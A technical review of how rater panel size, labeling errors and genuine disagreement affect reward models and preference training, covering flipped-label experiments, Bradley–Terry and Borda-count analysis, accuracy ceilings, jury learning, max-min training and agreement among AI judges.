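Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) varied the panel size in *ALTRA-TEST* to test whether a language model can replace a human rater. Their test draws k human ratings for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the k with the language model's rating and recalculates alpha. The model passes if repeated resampling shows that the replacement doesn't increase disagreement by more than a set margin. The margin is 10% for panels of three and shrinks for larger panels, where one member has less influence.

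Panels of 3, 5, 7 and 10 raters were tried on six datasets, including DICES-350. Of 55 verdicts, 49 were the same with three raters as with ten. In the other six, the model failed with three raters and narrowly passed with ten.

The number of items mattered more than the number of ratings per item. In simulations with known right answers, the test accepted 96% of the models that made fewer errors than the human raters when it had three ratings on each of 200 items. With six ratings on each of 100 items, which cost the same, it accepted only 88%. Choices between two labels were harder to test than choices among four: with the standard six ratings on each of 200 items, the test accepted 82% of the better models with two labels and 98% with four.

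Three raters may be enough for a stable verdict on a replacement rater but too few to label the data, because an average of three ratings is less reliable than an average of ten. Alpha averages over pairs of raters, so its expected value doesn't depend on panel size. On DICES-350, alpha was about 0.20. If errors are independent, Spearman–Brown gives a reliability of 0.43 for the average of three raters and 0.71 for the average of ten.

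Omar and colleagues also distinguish between preserving what raters agree on and representing their different perspectives. Representing perspectives takes more ratings, because their test needs at least three from each group on every item, or 15 per conversation for the five racial groups in DICES-350. The extra ratings can be worth the cost, since four models passed when panels came from all the raters, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

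Another version of the test rejects a model that makes the panel agree too much, because that would hide real variation in opinion. This version needs more items. A simulated model exactly as error-prone as the human raters passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

### One label or several for training

In training, rating errors can cancel across items as well as across raters of the same item. A reward model might, for example, learn how much people value accuracy by pooling thousands of comparisons. If each label is right with probability p, the number of comparisons needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)². When p is 84%, the estimate for OpenAI's contractors, a single label is worth 0.46 of a perfect one. A majority vote of three such labels is right 93% of the time and is worth 0.74 of a perfect label, but it costs three times as much as a single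 label.

A developer who buys 3,000 ratings can therefore get the equivalent of about 1,400 perfect labels by labeling 3,000 comparisons once, or about 740 by labeling 1,000 comparisons three times. In this simple model, single labels do better at any rater accuracy between 50% and 100%. The calculation assumes that new comparisons are free, that errors are independent, and that the reward model averages over wrong labels instead of memorizing them. If one person supplies all 3,000 labels, errors that come from that person's taste won't average out.

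Researchers have studied this choice since at least 2014, when Lin and colleagues considered relabeling but acknowledged that they lacked an effective method for choosing which examples to relabel. In 2017, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar examined learning from a single noisy label per example. *ActiveLab* (2023) provides a method for choosing which examples to relabel. For each new label, it decides whether to label a new example or relabel an old one. In its experiments, relabeling appeared vital when more than 20% of the labels were wrong. This doesn't necessarily contradict the calculation, because ActiveLab selects the examples that most need another label, whereas the calculation assumes that every comparison gets three labels.

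*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) reports that even relabeling randomly chosen examples improved a classifier compared with no relabeling. Both papers deal with classification, where each example has a right category. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* also assumes that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong categories. Preferences may not fit these assumptions. If raters disagree because two answers are equally good, or because they want different things, another label won't correct an error.

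It is also hard to tell whether the error rate in preference data exceeds the 20% threshold. The agreement rate of OpenAI's contractors could mean that 16% or 27% of their labels were wrong, depending on how often they guessed.

Recent work on preference data deals mostly with which comparisons to collect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set hardly improved a reward model. A model trained on 290,000 pairs from a checked collection of 16 million beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Collecting more pairs with one label each therefore doesn't always help, although checking and filtering pairs isn't the same as paying for a second human opinion. Fewer than 20 people did the human labeling, so the variance from differences between raters may remain however many pairs the developers add.

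*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends choosing more informative pairs when the budget is tight. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) suggests asking people to pick the best of several candidates, so that each comparison used in training is higher quality. But it underestimates the work by claiming that a knockout tournament can find the best of N candidates in about log₂ N comparisons. That is the number of rounds, and finding the best of eight takes seven comparisons over three rounds.

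Few studies seem to have directly compared one label per pair with several on preference data, although developers could do so without hiring anyone. MultiPref has four judgments per pair, so a developer could train one reward model on a single judgment for every pair and another on all four judgments for a random quarter of the pairs, then compare how well the two models predict new people's judgments of new pairs.

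## What unreliable labels do to the trained model

The reward model usually trains on a list of winning responses, with no record of who voted or how close the vote was, even when the developer buys several labels per pair. A label may be unreliable because the rater clicked on the wrong response or because the rater wanted something that most people don't. These two causes can produce identical labels, but they affect users very differently.

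### Random errors shrink the gap between scores

The loss that developers use to fit reward models comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

If a share p of people choose A, the gap is therefore ln(p/(1 − p)). When 80% choose A, it is 1.39.

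Now suppose that raters record the wrong choice at a rate e. A appears as the winner when a rater prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and records it wrongly, so its share becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the share falls to 0.68 and the gap to 0.75. A still gets the higher score, but the developer needs about 3.8 times as many comparisons to be equally confident that people prefer it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless answer as a coin toss instead of an error. Careless answers on 40% of comparisons have the same effect as errors on 20%, because half of the coin tosses give the correct answer.

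The smaller gap also weakens the language model's learned preference for A, by an amount that depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.5, a model that could give only A or B, and started out equally likely to give either, would end up giving A 94% of the time with accurate labels and 82% with the noisy ones.

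### A lasting split can produce the same labels

Suppose instead that 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With β = 1, the same language model would give A 60% of the time, matching the population. With β = 0.5 it would give A 69% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 98%. Without any penalty it would always give A, and 40% of people would never get the response they prefer.

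Raters could choose A over B 60% of the time because 40% of them prefer B, or because everybody prefers A but records the wrong choice 40% of the time. Adding a second rater for each pair wouldn't distinguish these cases, since two raters would agree 52% of the time in both. Asking the same raters again would, because those with lasting preferences would repeat every choice, while those making random errors would match their earlier answer only 52% of the time.

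This matters for training methods that correct for labeling errors by inverting the formula. A developer who assumed an error rate of 40% would correct the 60% share to (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.8) = 100%. That would be right if the other 40% of labels were errors, but if they reflected real disagreement, the correction would erase the minority view.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two responses, a reward model doesn't always follow the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons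 drawn evenly from all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

For example, suppose a chatbot can give a short answer, a detailed answer, or a rambling version of the detailed one. Sixty percent of people prefer them in that order. The other 40% want detail, so they rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second, and the short one last.

| Response | Against short | Against detailed | Against rambling | Borda count | Learned score |
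|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The short answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but the detailed answer gets the highest score because everybody prefers it to the rambling one. The reward model would predict that 58% of people prefer the detailed answer to the short one, but only 40% do. If the developer left out the rambling answer, the short answer would score highest. The scores therefore depend on which responses raters see as well as on what they prefer.

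Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to lie. Here, the 60% could make the short answer win by claiming to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one.

A reward model can also fail to capture how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, is a small nuisance to most users and very valuable to the rest. Suppose it makes 80% of users worse off by 0.2 and the other 20% better off by 10. Users are better off by 1.84 on average, but if every user consistently picks the answer that is better for them, 80% of the labels will go against including the information.

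Inconsistent choices can help here. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, high-income users are so close to indifferent that 45% of them will pick the response with the grant information. Nearly all low-income users will pick it too, so it would receive 56% of the labels overall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes a similar assumption about choices and finds that it limits how much average benefit an alignment method can lose. Random clicking errors don't help in this way, because they are just as common when a person cares a great deal.

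Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average value to people. Treating disagreement as error assumes this kind of noise. In practice, even the Borda result is an idealization. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing Dai and Fleisig, notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect data.

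### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers have tested the effect of random errors by reversing some labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its choices as correct. For both summaries and chatbot replies, they had a much smaller language model write eight responses to each prompt and grouped these into four pairs. They labeled the pairs with the reward model, added errors at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained the small model on the labeled pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

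When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula predicts this slow and then steep decline when data is plentiful, because the model can still learn the right order until the labels are almost random. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong, but with random labels it made the model worse. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between concentrating errors on close comparisons and spreading them evenly. Strengthening the penalty β didn't help, probably because errors already make the model learn too little from each preference.

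Recent experiments on newer models have mostly given similar results. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in two datasets. The table gives the trained model's win rate against its starting version.

| Model and method | Dataset | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | first | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
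| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | second | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | first | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | second | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | first | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | second | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

In one case, training with 40% of the labels flipped made the model worse than it was at the start. If the original labels already contained mistakes, the true error rate was above 40%. The corrected method, rDPO, did much better with Llama. Llama's win rate on the first dataset fell only from 88.0% without flips to 84.4% with 40% of the labels flipped, so most of the information evidently survives the flips, as the formula predicts.

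*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models trained on data with some flipped labels against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two are equally good. Ordinary DPO scored 45.9% when 10% of the labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. The paper's own method scored above 53% at every flip rate tested and did best at the highest, so its advantage must come partly from something other than repairing labels. The judge was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that fewer than 20 human raters helped train it, so the scores partly reflect those raters' taste.

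In *CompassDPO* (2026), every method also got worse as the share of flipped safety labels rose to 30%, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flipped labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the trend it had observed with perfect labels persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, although its theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when some labels are wrong.

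### Confident scores on divided pairs

*Diverging Preferences* provides the best evidence of what happens when raters want different things, which flipping labels at random can't show. It keeps the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed more than slightly about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Three of the researchers examined 50 of these pairs from each dataset to find the causes, and a pair could have more than one. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth. Mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed or considered unimportant, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than raters' errors. But they inferred the causes from the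 text without asking the raters, and no rater judged the same pair twice, so some of the disagreements about length could also come from momentary preferences that a rater wouldn't repeat.

They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every individual judgment. Ideally, a model gives the two responses in a pair similar scores when raters strongly disagree about them. They measured this by the chance that a pair with strong disagreement has a smaller score gap than a pair without it, where 0.5 would mean that the gap does not distinguish the two kinds of pairs.

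| Reward model | Training labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | majority | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry | all judgments | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | all judgments | 0.615 | 0.582 |

For the Bradley–Terry models, the gap was no smaller on the divided pairs. Two larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, at 0.494 and 0.400. Training on all judgments made the model less confident in general, not specifically about the divided pairs. The average predicted chance of the preferred response winning fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where MultiPref's raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on ties.

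Giving each response a single score is part of the problem, because a small gap between two scores can mean either that people don't mind which response they get or that they want opposite things. The model in the last row also predicts how much opinions of each response vary. It matched raters' choices as accurately as the other models did, and it identified divided pairs better than chance, although its score of 0.6 is still a weak signal. The text of the responses therefore contains some information about whether people will disagree.

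### Models that learn particular people

A model might also learn the habits of the few people who produced its data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), using BERT, an early language model, and three language-understanding datasets written by paid workers. On OpenBookQA, which had 84 writers, telling the model who wrote each question raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. On questions by writers absent from the training data, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split. On MNLI, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, the drop was never more than 5 points.

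However, these workers wrote the examples, and a writer's habits show up much more clearly in the data than a rater's, which can only affect which response is preferred. OpenAI's reward models, which learned from raters, were only 2.8 points less accurate on raters they hadn't trained on. That result is probably a better guide for preference data, although all of those raters had passed the same screening.

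In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of raters' identity more directly. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot responses to prompts involving gender, with an average of 3.1 raters per response. They then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

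Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. Women and men had the same Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity (0.38), so a developer who compared only agreement within each group would not have expected the models trained on their ratings to differ.

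These results show that the choice of raters changes the model, but they don't establish which group's labels are better, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to all the models. Conservative and Black raters had also given the original responses higher scores for emotional awareness, so training on their ratings may simply have put less pressure on the models to change.

### One rater, three raters or all the ratings

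The experiments with flipped labels didn't vary the number of raters, so applying their results to small panels requires assumptions. If raters err independently and all comparisons are equally hard, a majority vote of three would cut the share of wrong labels for OpenAI's contractors from 16% to 7%. Based on Gao and colleagues' results, that should improve the win rate by less than 10 points. This estimate doesn't account for the chance that three raters overrepresent one group, or for tastes that the three share. If the same three people label everything, labeling more items won't cancel out those shared tastes.

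Ali and colleagues come closest to measuring how panel size affects a trained model. They combined toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models on each version.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average of the raters | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

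The paper concludes that disagreement contains useful information that majority votes discard. But averaging also hides disagreement, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. The result fits at least as well with the view that adding raters averages out their errors. The fairest test of panel size is to compare the average with the first rater's label, since both give each response one label. In that comparison, using about three raters instead of one increased the reduction in toxicity by more than half.

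The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the amount of data differs. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels, about three times as many as averaging. Keeping only the responses on which raters were unanimous, about 15% of the total, leaves roughly 260. Three people using a five-point scale will also often give three different scores, leaving no majority. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which compares models trained on different sets of raters, also warns that different data can change a model by different amounts even when the number of training steps is the same. Nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models on panels of one, three, five and ten raters and asked new people to judge them.

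### How accurate a reward model can look

Developers usually test a reward model by how often it picks the same response as a human rater. Disagreement among raters limits this score. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, a model that always picks A will match a randomly chosen rater only 60% of the time, and no model can do better on that pair. A model can therefore get the highest possible score and still pick the response that 40% of people like less.

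The limit for a whole dataset depends on how the disagreement is spread. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair and agree with one another at rate A, the limit is (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. If they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit is A. All other cases fall in between. OpenAI's contractors agreed 73% of the time, so the limit for their data is between 73% and 84%. The reward models matched 69.6% of new raters' choices, which is somewhere between 3 and 14 points below the limit.

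Even a model trained for a single user can match only a limited share of that user's choices. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices after three days. By the same formulas, and ignoring ties, the most that any model could match is between 68% and 80% of one person's choices.

*TripScore* (2025), which evaluates travel plans, uses the higher limit to correct a model's accuracy. Its human raters agreed with each other 71.7% of the time when choosing among three options, which implies that each was right 83.9% of the time. The model agreed with the raters 60.3% of the time, which the correction converts to an accuracy of 68.9%. The correction assumes that every item is equally hard and that the model's errors are independent of the raters'. A model that has learned the raters' mistakes will agree with them more often, so the correction will overstate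 its accuracy.

When raters give scores, the highest correlation a model can reach with a panel's average is the square root of the panel's reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this to ratings of how safe streets look in photographs, where the single-rater reliability was only 0.138. A perfect model would correlate at 0.37 with one rater, 0.57 with the average of three, 0.67 with five, and 0.74 with the study's 7.4 raters per image. A developer who tests a model against a small panel could therefore mistake an excellent model for a poor one.

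Developers can also set the limit too high by comparing raters with a majority that includes their own votes. Someone who guesses at random will match a majority of five 69% of the time if their vote is one of the five. This may have happened in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated designs. The paper reports a limit of 0.741 for a single designer and an accuracy of 0.611 for its trained model. The designers' overall rankings had an alpha of about 0.19. At that level of agreement, a designer should match a majority that includes their own vote about 75% of the time, but the majority of the other four about 60% of the time. If the majorities used to calculate the 0.741 limit included each designer's own vote, the model may already be about as good as another designer.

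Selecting clear majorities inflates the limit further. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), fifteen people compared each pair of recordings from commercial speech generators. On pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of listeners agreed with it. But when the researchers split the listeners into random halves, the two majorities matched only 53% of the time. If fifteen people voted by tossing coins and a developer kept only the pairs with at least eleven votes on one side, about 76% of the votes would also agree with the majority.

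*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this circularity by estimating the limit from half the raters and testing the model on the other half. If a model still exceeds the limit, the paper treats this as a sign of a mistake, such as test labels leaking into the training data, rather than proof that the model is superhuman.

High agreement with raters doesn't prove that a reward model is valid either. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on the half of Anthropic's data in which raters had chosen the more helpful response. It matched 72.6% of raters' choices on new comparisons, more than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's raters and researchers. They then tested it on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. It scored the harmful response higher than the safe one in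 52.4% of pairs, compared with only 3.7% for a reward model trained on the raters' judgments of harmlessness.

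## What can be done with a panel that stays small

A developer who can't hire more than three or five raters can still get better feedback from them, but the remedy has to fit the reason they disagree. Past ratings can show that one rater is harsh or careless, but not what a group missing from the panel would have said, and they can't settle whether a chatbot must tell its users that it is an AI.

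### Learning from past ratings

Regularized averaging reduces random error by mixing the panel's answer with the usual answer on earlier items:

estimate = γ × (usual share) + (1 − γ) × (panel's share)

Suppose that raters call 30% of responses harmful overall, and all three members of a panel call one response harmful. The panel's share is 100%, but three people would also be unanimous about a third of the time if only 70% of the population thought the response harmful. If the overall rate gets a weight of γ = 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 100% = 72%. If ratings follow the Spearman–Brown model, the best γ is 1 minus the panel's reliability. For three raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.3, the best γ is 0.44. Shrinking the estimates makes them less extreme, but it can't change which of two responses ranks higher if both have three raters, because it moves both panels' shares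 toward the overall rate by the same proportion.

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, compared regularized averaging with a method that learns the habits of individual raters. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, to be answered on a scale from −5 to +5. They then used panels of 2 to 18 people to predict how a separate group of 19 had answered. The second method is a small neural network that learns from other questions how the 19 tend to answer when each panel member gives a particular score, so it can learn, for example, that one member is harsher than most.

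With answers converted to a five-point scale, the network needed only about 10 people to do as well as regularized averaging with 18. With yes-or-no answers, it needed 17. A yes-or-no answer contains little information about how harsh a rater is, so a developer using this method has reason to ask how much better a response is as well as which one is better. With five-point scores, the network needed 44% fewer people to predict the whole distribution, but only 29% fewer to predict the share of people on each side, which is the quantity reward models learn.

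The network must first be trained on a larger group's answers. In the researchers' example, 20 extra people rate 1,000 items, which takes 20,000 ratings. This is worthwhile if the developer would otherwise buy 20 ratings for each of 10,000 items, because the total falls from 200,000 to 160,000. A 29% saving would make a panel of three as useful as about 4.2 raters, but buying the additional 1.2 ratings per item would be cheaper for any project with fewer than about 16,000 items. The network is also specific to particular people, so a developer who replaces a panel member has to train it again. Kagrecha and colleagues tested it only on survey questions, not on pairs of chatbot responses.

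### Scoring raters against themselves

In a panel of three, repeating some items can help show whether a rater who often disagrees with the other two is careless or holds a different view. Kagrecha and colleagues repeated about 20 questions, each answered on an 11-point scale, and people changed their answers by an average of 1.54 points. Averages for individual raters ranged from 0.45 to 4.18 points. Clicking at random would produce an average change of about 3.6 points, so at least one of the 39 raters may have been guessing. The repeats added only about 2% to the work.

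Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, estimate a rater's consistency without repeating any items. They show a language model ten of the rater's labels and ask it to predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, they remove the rater as inconsistent. This is meant to keep raters whose views are unusual but coherent, whom a test of agreement with others might reject.

They tried this on two datasets of offensive comments and compared it with CrowdTruth, which scores raters by their agreement with others. After removing the inconsistent raters, they had the language model predict what Democrats, Republicans and independents would find offensive. On comments about cable news, the model's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was between 0.56 and 0.62, compared with about 0.45 after filtering with CrowdTruth. On the other dataset, the gain was only about 0.03.

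This comparison favors their method, because the same language model chose the raters and was evaluated in the final test, and the test labels came from the raters it had kept. Removing people whose labels a model predicts poorly will make the remaining labels easier for it to predict. Many of the individual scores must also be very uncertain. In the larger dataset, each set of 20 comments went to the same five people, so a typical rater had only ten comments left for testing. With ten comments, even simple accuracy has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

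A rater who always approves the longer answer would also pass, because they are easy to predict. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably tell justified disagreement from inconsistency, and that the language model's own biases may affect the scores. The method also removed about 30% of the raters from one dataset and 45% from the other. A developer with three raters can hardly drop one, so a low score is more useful as a reason to repeat some items with that person and ask about their answers.

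### Juries of predicted raters

If groups judge differently, a developer can train a model to predict each rater's answer and then choose whose predicted answers to count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this with 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. The model learns from the comment's text, the rater's demographic groups and an ID number for each rater. It works much like a film recommendation system, which predicts a viewer's opinion partly from the opinions of people with similar tastes.

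To judge a new comment, the developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four racial groups. The system draws 100 such juries from the people in the dataset, predicts each juror's score and averages the scores within each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages. The system also shows how much the juries differed, so the developer can see whether the result depended on which members of a group it drew.

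For new comments and familiar raters, jury learning's predictions missed a rater's score by an average of 0.61 points. The error was 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everybody, and 0.81 for a version that knew the raters' groups but not their identities. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from knowing the individual, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that groups reveal little about one person. Knowing the raters also made the errors more equal across groups. The ordinary classifier missed Black raters' scores by 1.12 points and Asian raters' by 0.83, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for jury learning.

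Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to choose juries. The 16 moderators whose choices they could analyze included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data had, and their juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's verdicts. The make-up of the juries may account for only part of these reversals, because the models differed as well as the jurors.

Jury learning needs many raters in total, though it can work with five per comment. The toxicity dataset had 17,280 raters, each of whom labeled at least 20 comments. If the same three people label everything, a model may learn to predict each of them very well, but every jury will consist of those three. A jury can't represent a group that has no members in the data, and Gordon and colleagues' interface doesn't allow juries to include a group with too few raters. A developer can avoid this by spreading the same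 number of ratings over many people, even if each item still gets only three.

Another option is to predict the share of people who would give each answer. Gordon and colleagues object that this tells a developer how many people disagree, but not who they are. The shares are also difficult to predict with few ratings per item. A reward model in *Diverging Preferences* that predicts a mean and a variance was trained on pairs with several judgments each, but it identified the pairs on which raters disagreed only somewhat better than chance. If all the ratings come from three permanent raters, such a model can learn only how much those three disagree.

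### Training for the worst-off group

Even a developer who can perfectly predict who disagrees must still decide what the language model should do. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) proposes training the model for whichever group is worst off. The developer first chooses the number of groups, and each group gets its own reward model. The method assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It doesn't require data on the raters' race, gender or other characteristics.

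The language model then trains on the objective

maximize the lowest group's average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

At each step, max-min training finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the more common practice of training on a weighted sum of several rewards. In max-min training, the weight moves to whichever reward is currently lowest.

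Chakraborty and colleagues show why a single reward model can fail a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, one reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 49%, no better than chance, and at ten to one it was 42%. The two-to-one result is particularly relevant to a panel of three with one dissenter.

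The evidence for the remedy is weaker. The method sorted 60 simulated raters into the right groups after four rounds, but each simulated rater followed one of two written preferences more neatly than real people do. The paper mostly compares its results with a single reward model trained on unequal groups, although max-min training seems to have used equal ones. Compared with a single reward model that also learned from equal groups, max-min training raised the second group's win rate by 8, 2 and 3 percentage points in three experiments. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and none of these gains is clearly more than chance.

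With three real raters, a "group" could be one person, and max-min training might then protect that person's quirks as much as the needs of a large minority. The developer would also have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would fit the data equally well but could change which group appears worst off.

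### Declaring principles and reviewing disagreements

No amount of averaging would resolve the three psychiatrists' disagreement over disclaimers. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve such disagreements and learn from them. One way to do this is to have raters state their principles before they see any responses. Another is to send strongly disputed responses to a reviewer instead of averaging the scores.

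No published trial seems to have tested either procedure with feedback for AI systems. The psychiatrists described their outlooks only after they had finished scoring. Nvidia used a related trigger for HelpSteer2, but it sent disputed responses to two more raters rather than asking what the dispute was about.

Before rating, each psychiatrist could declare whether they think a response must state that it comes from an AI, and the developer could store these declarations with the labels. This would take little effort. The declarations are most useful for finding policy questions that someone has to decide before training begins.

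Review would take much more work if the developer didn't settle those questions first. For example, if a 2-point gap on boundaries triggered a review, at least 45% of the responses would need one, because Rater A gave a 4 and Rater C gave a 2 on 163 of the 360. Most of those reviews would probably repeat the same argument about disclaimers. A developer could settle the rule on disclaimers once, subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores, and review only the large gaps that remain.

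Reviewing only split verdicts also misses disagreements that don't show up in a small panel. If 60% of psychiatrists would approve a response and 40% would reject it, three psychiatrists will be unanimous 28% of the time and five will be unanimous 9% of the time. For responses about suicide, a developer might therefore review some unanimous verdicts as well.

### Adding AI raters

Language models are the cheapest raters to add, and they often agree with one another well enough to look trustworthy. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared five of them with an amateur and a professional annotation team on a difficult task. All judged the same 90 research questions. They read abstracts of later papers and decided whether those papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, asked it again without answering it, or ignored it.

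| Raters compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Amateur and professional team | 0.17 |
| A human rater and a model | −0.03 to 0.26 |
| Two models | 0.20 to 0.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

A developer who checked the two newest models only against each other would report a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the agreement between the human raters. The highest kappa between a human and a model is 0.26 and the lowest between two models is 0.20, so Mao's table caption overstates the contrast with its claim that every pair of models agreed more than any human and model did. The kappa between the human raters is also uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.32. It comes from only 90 questions and two raters, one of whom had created a system under evaluation.

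GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest agreement, 0.71. They chose "answered" for only 2 and 4 of the 90 questions, respectively, while GPT-4.1 chose it for 25. Because they almost never used that label, their choice among four options was closer to a choice between two, which made it easier to agree.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all four labels, so their agreement needs another explanation. If they and the human raters were aiming at the same answers with independent errors, the square-root formula predicts a human-model kappa of about √(0.17 × 0.60) = 0.32. Both models scored 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with the amateur. The models probably share a standard or a set of mistakes that the people don't, but there are too few questions to tell which.

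Agreement between models is not evidence that they are independently correct. Language models learn from much of the same text, and model judges in a study usually get the same instructions, so they can easily make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine model judges did.

Items with known answers are a better test. Mao gave GPT-4.1 research questions with abstracts retrieved for other questions, so the right verdict was nearly always "ignored". GPT-4.1 found relevant progress in 20% of these cases, compared with 74% when the abstracts belonged to the question. Agreement with other models that have the same tendency would not reveal these mistakes. Consistency is also weak evidence that a model's verdicts are right. GPT-4.1 matched its own earlier verdicts at kappas above 0.9, but the kappa was 0.57 when Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept their definitions.

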